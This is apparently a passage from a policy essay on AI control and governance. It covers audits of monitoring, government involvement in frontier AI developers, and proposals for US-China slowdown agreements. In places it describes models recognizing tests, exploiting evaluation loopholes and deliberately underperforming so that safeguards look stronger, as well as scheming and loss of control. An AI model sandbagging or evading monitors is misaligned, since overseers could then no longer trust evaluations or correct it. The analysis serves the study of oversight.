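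Laws can make this worse by requiring a specific measure too early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people unprotected. A statute that demanded 100% coverage would be easy to enforce but would encourage developers to put their resources into the wrong measure.

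The reply is that a measure outsiders can test is still better than a company's private assurance, which gives them no figure at all. Auditors could go beyond measuring coverage by inserting a known number of harmful actions into the activity under review and counting how many the monitor flags. If it caught 45 out of 50, the auditor would estimate that it catches 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 79% to 96%. This test would immediately expose the cheaper monitor. The result would hold only for the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor had thought to insert, and a scheming model might well choose another kind.

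The pilot review at OpenAI supports the reply. An auditor who had only read OpenAI's policies could have concluded that its monitoring was thorough. METR and Redwood Research found the gaps by working directly with the systems. This was a single review at a company that had agreed to it, but it suggests that the quality of an audit depends heavily on the auditor's access. A law that required hands-on testing would do more for control than one that required a longer report.

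Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Control audits are partly protected from this because they test what a model is able to do. But if the red team uses the model itself to plan the attack and the model deliberately performs badly, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Using human attackers or a different model reduces that risk but makes the audit slower and more expensive, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer the cheaper audit.

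## National security bodies as customers, partners or owners

Regulators and auditors check a developer's work from outside, but defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the offices that coordinate them also want to use what the developer makes. These national security bodies can get involved at four levels, each giving them more power than the last: buying models; sharing intelligence and helping protect models from theft; directing companies under existing government powers; and running an AI project themselves. AI control needs staff, computing power, enough time, leaders who accept the burden, and someone who can check the work. Government involvement can help or harm each of these.

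### Influence without ownership

Some AI governance researchers expect the US government to gain influence over AI developers one step at a time, as events seem to demand it. They call this process soft nationalization. The government might first require reports, then restrict customers or computing power, then vet employees or classify research. It would take full ownership only as a last resort. These researchers think the government is unlikely to repeat the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb, though people who expect governments to take over AI often imagine this.

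The US government may have several reasons not to take over AI companies. US policymakers generally favour private competition and tend to credit it with the country's lead in AI. The AI teams at companies such as Google and Meta are closely tied to the rest of the business, so seizing them would cause enormous legal and financial problems. The government also mainly wants power over uses of AI that affect cybersecurity, weapons and foreign rivals, and it doesn't need to own a company to get that.

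Critics reply that these obstacles matter only while officials think of AI as a normal industry. They argue that a government could find the money and legal authority if it believed that superintelligence was close and would determine who held power in the world. The researchers answer that officials' beliefs change slowly, so smaller steps will probably come first. In 2026 the US government took smaller steps when it cut one developer out of military supply chains and restricted exports of that developer's best models. But it lifted the export restrictions after 18 days, which shows that government influence can also shrink.

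The same researchers expect that the US government will not slow frontier AI unless rival countries agree to do the same. If this is right, greater involvement would give the government more power to impose AI control, but would not make it more willing to delay development until that control is in place.

### Buying models

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that four US AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Defense Department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small for companies of this size. The department has more leverage through its power to bar its contractors from using certain AI, which it used against Anthropic the following year.

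The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked for two exceptions because it did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans and considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. By May, Harris and Cho report, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not Anthropic's.

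Hegseth had issued one designation under each of two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in California struck one down. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the law in the California case applies only if the company has a bad motive, whereas the majority in Washington decided that the law in its case does not require one. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November.

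The dispute matters for AI control because of what the appeals court counted as a risk, though neither of the exceptions Anthropic wanted is a control measure. According to Steptoe, the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

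Incident response relies on a similar power, the ability to shut down a misbehaving model remotely. A developer with that ability can also shut the model down during a military operation. After this ruling, a company that wants defence contracts has a reason to give up that ability, and on a classified network it may not be able to see what its model is doing anyway. The military would then need its own staff who know how to monitor the model and stop it.

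The Pentagon's worry is serious because people could die if a model stopped cooperating during active operations. The same worry could make the military a demanding customer for AI control. A scheming model might also fail at a critical moment, and armed forces have long experience of guarding against disloyal insiders. A defence ministry that took misalignment seriously might pay for monitoring that commercial customers would not pay for. But the Pentagon's case against Anthropic concerned the risk of the company interfering with its model, not of the model acting on its own.

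In October, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk. Their argument is a prediction, and Anthropic's experience was mixed. Contractors became more cautious about its products, but Harris and Cho also report a surge in public use of Claude. A company with many other customers may lose less by opposing the Pentagon than one that depends on government work.

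### Help with intelligence and security

Even a very rich company may be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that preventing such theft may be impossible without government help. A thief can run a stolen model without any of the developer's control measures.

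Theft also removes lead time. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and would lose the whole lead if a rival stole its best model. With a 50% chance of theft, its expected lead is three months. If a government helps it reduce that chance to 10%, the expected lead rises to 5.4 months. The developer could spend the extra time on control, though the arrangement doesn't require it to.

Intelligence agencies could also tell a developer how far behind its foreign rivals are. A company that thinks a rival is two months behind when the true gap is eight months will rush unnecessarily. But an agency that wants faster progress may share alarming reports more readily than reassuring ones, and the company would have no way to check them.

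Developers can offer a government help in return. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company makes four commitments to the US government:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious misuse and share its findings on threats before it publishes them.
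- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Government testers could give independent evidence about a model, and some have access to intelligence that private evaluators lack. Anthropic promises them access before broad release, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. The joint teams will need skilled staff and computing power. They will help AI control if the government's priorities include misaligned models, but otherwise they will compete with control research for the same people.

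So far, the US government has mostly concentrated on threats from people. In November the Justice Department created its own AI task force. It will protect US technology from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Some protections against theft also work against misaligned models. For example, strict limits on who can access a model's files also make it harder for the model to copy them. But keeping outsiders out does little about a model that already has permission to work inside the system.

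### Directing companies under existing powers

A US president's broadest power may be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities.

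Together, these powers might allow a president to take over frontier AI in practice without buying any company. The government could require chipmakers and data centres to serve its own project first. If the project used enough of the available computing power, private developers would still exist, but nobody outside the project could complete a frontier training run.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act appears to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. A president who used the Act could at least point to a law, but opponents would say that Congress never meant it to shut down private research.

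The Act could give the government the power to halt a race between US companies. A president would find it harder to use the Act to halt AI development altogether, because its purpose is to increase production for national defence.

The government has already used another existing power, export controls, to stop access to a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both were offline three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department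 had sent the letter.

A government order caused Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic went further than the order required. It shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The government has not published its evidence. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence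 for either model. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A government that can cut off customers' access to a model within hours, without a new law, could in principle respond to a control failure just as fast. But the Fable 5 order would have been badly suited to a control failure because it restricted people by nationality. American employees could have kept using the model for sensitive work inside the company, and the order shut out foreign employees whatever their job. If a third of a company's control team were foreign nationals, such an order would remove a third of the people monitoring the model while the model kept running.

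Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but its position is reasonable. A developer that can't tell what will trigger an order to block deployment can't prepare by improving its control measures, and may decide its effort is better spent on good relations with officials.

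### A central government project

In the most direct form of involvement, the government would build advanced AI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how such a project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise. She warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving AI to private companies would.

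The best argument for a central project is that it would end the race between the companies it absorbed. Its leaders could pause without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and they could protect one set of models better than several. But a foreign rival would remain, and governments may hate losing to each other more than companies do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, most of the benefit of cutting the number of teams from five to two disappears if enmity also rises from 0.5 to 1, the level at which teams consider it a disaster to lose. The chance of disaster then falls by at most ten percentage points.

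The quality of the project's control measures also matters. Two companies that each had a 10% risk of causing a takeover would have a combined risk of 19%. A single project with a 10% risk would be much safer than that, but one with a 20% risk would be slightly worse.

Secrecy could increase the project's risk by keeping out reviewers like those who found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The project might also choose staff partly by whether they can get a security clearance. Many AI safety researchers are not US citizens, so the project could have plenty of computing power and still lack people who know how to run control measures. To address this, it could clear a few outside experts early, but they could not warn the public if the project ignored them.

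A central project would also give a few people great power. Control measures that protect people from an AI system do not protect them from the officials who give it orders. Hastings-Woodhouse includes "internal power grabs" among the crises such a project should plan for.

### What a hurried government would keep

Hastings-Woodhouse sets three priorities for the project's leaders. They should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people, and remain willing to abandon a rapid push for AGI if the evidence suggests it cannot be done safely. They should also plan from the start for what happens after they succeed, including how to use their advantage without resorting to violence or provoking an attack.

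She also proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts. A government in a hurry would probably keep the features that help it win or cost it little time, and weaken those that could stop the work:

| Safety feature | What it involves | Likely to survive a rush? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, emergency channels, and protection for staff who object | Reports yes, protected objections less so |
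| Pause protocols | Risk levels at which work must stop, and a safety case before each new stage | Probably only on paper |
| Board oversight | Technical experts whom Congress empowers to block training or wider permissions for AI | Unlikely |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | Probably, but with little power |
| Geopolitics division | Staff who track adversaries and plan for crises | Almost certainly |
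| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with international limits on AI | Possibly, as a small research effort |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI's role in research, with more oversight as research speeds up | The automation yes, the limits less so |

National security bodies already report urgent information well. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A project's leaders could learn about a dangerous model faster through a similar channel than through any company's committee. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to decide.

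A quick warning helps only if somebody is willing to stop. The board is meant to ensure this, since its members could refuse to approve the next training run even if the project's leaders wanted to go ahead. But Congress would have to pass a law to create the board, and the president would have to accept that a group of experts could overrule him on a national priority. That is a lot to expect of a government that started the project because it fears coming second.

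The limits on automated research are the closest of the seven features to AI control. They would set out what AI systems may do without approval and require closer supervision as AI speeds up the work. But a government in a hurry would have the strongest reason to loosen them, because AI systems that do research without waiting for people are probably the fastest route to AGI.

The US military accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, including a rule that no one may handle them alone. That is some reason for hope, since armed forces will put up with inconvenience when they fear an accident or a disloyal insider. But an AI project would need its controls before it won its race, and the United States did not begin fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons until the 1960s, long after it had won the race to build them.

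### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the US government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its mission is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the interests of Americans, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The government has not announced a central project.

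The task force has 120 days to write a report, so it should be due around the start of February 2027. The report will assess the risks of AI and how much responsibility the federal government should have for it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The task force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen its response under existing powers. However, Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect industry to remain the main manager of risk.

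Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he told CNBC on 30 September that it would not be sound strategy for the United States to back away while other countries went ahead. He argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI. He also compared the government's approach to AI with its approach to early aviation, when it promoted both flying and safety.

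His main argument is that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would leave the country better able to deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. That makes sense for a danger such as cyberattacks by a hostile state, but it is much weaker for misalignment, since the first country to build a model it cannot control will be the first to face the consequences. His argument is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the country has "a very big lead", because if the lead is that big, the country can give up some of it to work on safety.

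The task force's early plans resemble the safety features that a hurried government would be expected to keep. Its list includes better incident reporting but not a power to halt training, and tracking foreign rivals is already Clayton's job as intelligence director. The comparison is rough because the task force does not build AI and has not yet published its recommendations.

Its membership may matter to developers as much as its report. Hindustan Times lists Hegseth among the members, so the official who designated Anthropic a supply chain risk will help decide what the government asks of AI companies. A company considering a safeguard that the Pentagon might dislike will probably take his role into account.

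Clayton's opposition to a pause has not stopped companies from slowing down by choice. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay almost two months after he took the job. The government could make such decisions easier or harder. If the task force recommended clear grounds for halting a dangerous model, including one in internal use, every US developer would know what level of control it had to achieve. If it mainly recommended giving agencies faster access to new models, developers would have another customer pressing them to move quickly. The government may extend the task force beyond 120 days or transfer its work to an agency, so whatever approach it chooses could outlast the task force.

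## Rivalry between states and agreements to slow down

A government that stopped its own AI companies from racing each other would still have to worry about foreign ones. The common rule in Gan's model reduced the risk of catastrophe so much because it bound every developer, but a US law would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post about a proposed US-China agreement, roughly estimates that the United States is eight months ahead of China. If that is right, and the US government makes its companies work at half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead would last 16 months. US developers would make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so control researchers would have eight more months than they would at full speed. The government would then have to lift the limit or let China move ahead.

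If the United States slowed down alone, it might gain more time than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress largely depends on US progress, so Chinese developers would slow down if US developers did. In the example, if China's pace fell to three quarters of its original speed, the lead would last 32 months and control researchers would gain 16 months. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

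Some US officials, including Clayton, would probably consider even eight months too much to give up. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote and dispute that remark, arguing that the United States could lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that the winner could lose control of its own AI.

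### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work, are also reasons not to race. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman try to show that anyone who accepts both assumptions should fear a race, but they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

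Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly, because rivals could match slow gains or intervene before they added up. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

A nuclear-armed rival that believed this, and saw a US project close to success, would expect to lose the ability to defend itself. It might attack data centres and chip factories first, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack:

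- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But the construction, power use and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- The rival might hold off because it expected to win. But it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

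Better security against spies helps the United States keep its lead in AI, but a rival that cannot steal the work has more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat every army would do the most damage if it were misaligned, and that a sudden leap in capability would leave the least time to develop new control measures. A race would also give each government a reason to move people and computing power from control research to capability research.

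If control worked, the few officials or executives in charge of the AI would have as decisive an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Because they would have built it quickly and in secret, elected representatives would have had little chance to set limits. The project could therefore end democracy, even though it was meant to protect it.

### How well the premises hold up

In a collection published by RAND in 2025, the political scientist James Fearon disputed that superintelligence would be decisive, arguing that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, states have less to gain by racing and less reason to attack the leader. But Rendall and colleagues observe that an unfounded fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A misaligned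 system could also do enormous harm even if it could not locate nuclear-armed submarines.

The assumption that governments are well informed is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. A government might also see what superintelligence could do for its armed forces but think misalignment is a minor problem. Such a government would race, while the fully informed government that Katzke and Futerman describe would hold back. Clayton's case for being first seems closer to the partly informed government's view, since it concerns adversaries much more than misaligned models.

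Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even if verification is far from perfect.

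Other payoffs give very different answers. In the table, a state that holds back alone does only one point worse than in a mutual race, although the case for racing is that falling behind threatens the state's existence. If holding back alone scored −20, a state would need to be at least 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone scored 12, racing would be best whatever the rival did.

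How much leaders value winning a race depends on how they rate their chances of surviving war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. Suppose they value a safe victory at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and everything else at 0. If they give themselves an 80% chance of surviving each danger, they have a 51% chance of surviving all three, so racing is worth 10.2, slightly more than restraint. At 70% each, racing is worth only 6.9. Better control measures could therefore make racing more attractive by raising leaders' confidence that they could win safely.

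An agreement also depends on telling a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use much the same systems and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They think superintelligence is different because it would need the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. That distinction looks weaker in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to frontier models and a limit on the largest training runs would also limit those products.

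### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to attack a project that threatens them, but they see this as a possible source of stability. In their account, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would know that its rivals could sabotage the attempt. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. The sabotage might escalate from covert operations that damage training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

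The strategy includes ways to keep the threat from causing a war. States would make clear in advance how they would respond to different acts, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They would continue to compete in business and military AI, which the strategy permits as long as no state seems about to win the race outright.

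Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, which is an advantage when two governments distrust each other. In principle, states could also use it to punish carelessness, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fear a rival that loses control of its AI as well as one that keeps it. But foreign intelligence services can find a data centre much more easily than they can judge whether the monitoring inside it works. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee control researchers any definite amount of time, because a state could develop AI at full speed until its rival was about to act, and neither side would know exactly when that was.

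The main difficulty with deterrence is the lack of a clear alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point about a similar scheme. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a state would need experts to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and experts disagree. A government might act too late, or it might attack for an unrelated reason and claim to be preventing a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues propose clearer warnings and more transparency, but both require some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

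### Slowing everyone at once

Instead of threatening each other, developers and governments could agree on a common limit. The main proposals differ in what they would restrict and who would have to consent:

| Proposal | Limit | Verification | Who must agree | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Thresholds for automated AI research | Outside evaluators inside companies | Companies and their government, then other countries | Depends on the thresholds |
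| Plan A | A capability ceiling that rises in steps | Chip tracking and inspected data centres | The United States and China, then others | About ten years |
| Halt | No superintelligence projects | Satellites, whistleblowers, auditors and checks built into chips | At least the United States and China | As long as the halt lasts |

The mildest proposal is pacing, which means slowing AI development. Both *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, call for it. Amodei sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was the only step it could take alone.

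The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has suggested how pacing could work. Analysts would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would directly restrict internal deployment.

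Kokotajlo's shorter-term proposals include a simpler limit, under which companies might have to use 80% of their computing power for customers and could use only 20% for research and development. If a company now used 50% for research, a rough estimate from the square-root rule in Gan's model is that the limit would slow its progress by about 37% at a given level of capability and computing power.

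People who object to slowing down often point to lost benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. IFP takes this seriously and replies that its limits would apply only if automated research brought serious risks. That makes pacing easier to accept now, but someone still has to decide when a company has crossed the threshold. Companies would have the same incentive to deny crossing it that Anthropic reported under its earlier policy. Thresholds that bind only US companies would also leave the problem of China unsolved until Amodei's third step succeeded.

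### A verified deal between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, goes much further and describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, and the whole world would pause new training runs while negotiations continued. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a project contributor speaking only for himself, explains how the two countries could verify a deal without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres, then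 move them to licensed sites that the other country could inspect.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The technology for monitoring the sites does not exist yet, but the contributor thinks engineers could develop it in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre that could check computations without exposing secrets. Money would not be the main obstacle. 80,000 Hours summarises Kokotajlo's estimate as under $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

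Companies would continue to train models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once their systems matched the best human experts. Nobody would yet be sure that these systems were aligned, so their safety case would rest mainly on AI control. Guards and restricted connections would keep the models inside their data centres, AI from other companies and countries would monitor them, and red teams would test the defences constantly. The contributor accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan does not allow one at that stage. Meanwhile, vast numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment, and the pause could continue if they failed to solve it.

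A deal like this would give a country time to carry out AI control, but it wouldn't guarantee that the country did it well, since inspectors would have the same trouble as auditors in judging a monitor. Plan A tries to make up for this by requiring developers to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can find dangerous practices.

### Cheating on the deal

A government could hide some chips and keep racing. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that China would do this with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and estimates that the hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's square-root rule also suggests that such a project would be slow. With 1.5% of the computing power, it would move at about 12% of its full speed, so a year's work would take about eight years.

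Better algorithms would shorten that period. If they every year halved the computing power needed for a given result (an invented figure), then after six years the hidden chips could do what 96% of the country's chips could do at the start. Since Plan A requires open research, the hidden project could copy many of the improvements.

Kokotajlo replies that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, which would have the same algorithms and far more computing power. This argument is convincing while the open projects continue to advance, but less so once they pause at a fixed level and the covert project keeps going. He admits that better chips and algorithms would eventually make any such agreement impossible to verify, so the countries have to solve alignment within a decade or two.

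Either government could also leave the deal openly. By then the world might have 100 times as much computing power as before, and by Gan's rule the new race would go ten times as fast. Plan A proposes making the extra computing power easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or each could build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a war. Kokotajlo's examples are US data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

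*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would accept this arrangement, because each would be putting much of its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, and the country that depended less on AI might gain by destroying everybody's chips. The deal also has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. US regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach an agreement.

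One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. The critic also questioned whether China would think it needed a deal, since it may not fall further behind. The author conceded that this would weaken China's interest in a deal but said it would strengthen America's. That is reasonable, but a deal needs both countries to be worried enough at the same time.

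Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

### A complete halt

Katzke and Futerman would ban superintelligence projects and leave other AI to separate agreements. They rely mainly on satellites to spot large data centres, with help from whistleblowers, outside auditors and checks built into chips. They expect little need for enforcement, because a state would have no reason to build superintelligence if it had some confidence that the others weren't building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, proposed much harsher enforcement in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such an agreement.

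The AI Futures Project considered a complete and permanent pause but did not recommend it. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives as reasons that the pause would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely a covert project would be to succeed. Arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. START and New START limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before New START expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Some supporters of a halt reply that countries could destroy many of their existing chips, so that any new race would begin with less computing power.

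A halt would let AI control researchers keep working on today's models without stronger ones constantly arriving. But they could not test their measures on the stronger models that will need them most, and they would not have expert-level AI to help them. Kokotajlo thinks that a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. A supporter of a halt could answer that it is dangerous to rely on AI systems for alignment research before anyone knows whether they can be trusted. Whether a halt is better depends partly on how well control would work on those systems, which nobody has yet been able to test.

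Katzke and Futerman conclude that political will is a bigger obstacle than verification. Any agreement to slow AI requires leaders who already believe a race is dangerous, and so far the two governments most concerned have agreed to much less than a slowdown.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no limit on developing it. Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* that officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

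The incident channel could matter a great deal if AI control failed. If a US company's model broke into a Chinese power grid, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either country would convince the other that such an incident was not deliberate. A direct line would help, but the investor Stephen Wu notes in the same article that its value depends on how the two sides define an incident and who answers the call.

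US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could spread better control measures without either country slowing down. But it might miss internal deployment if both countries looked only at tests before release.

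Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but not how fast companies develop it, and neither government has explained how the other could check that it is complying.

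Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He gave no details there, and it is unclear whether the new AI dialogue held its own session in November. He also said he would forbid US companies to build data centres abroad, but had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would rule out Plan A's idea of placing data centres where a rival could safely destroy them.

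The United States and China continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*. The restrictions may lengthen the US lead, which would give American developers more time to work on control, but they also give China reason to suspect that the United States only wants to win.

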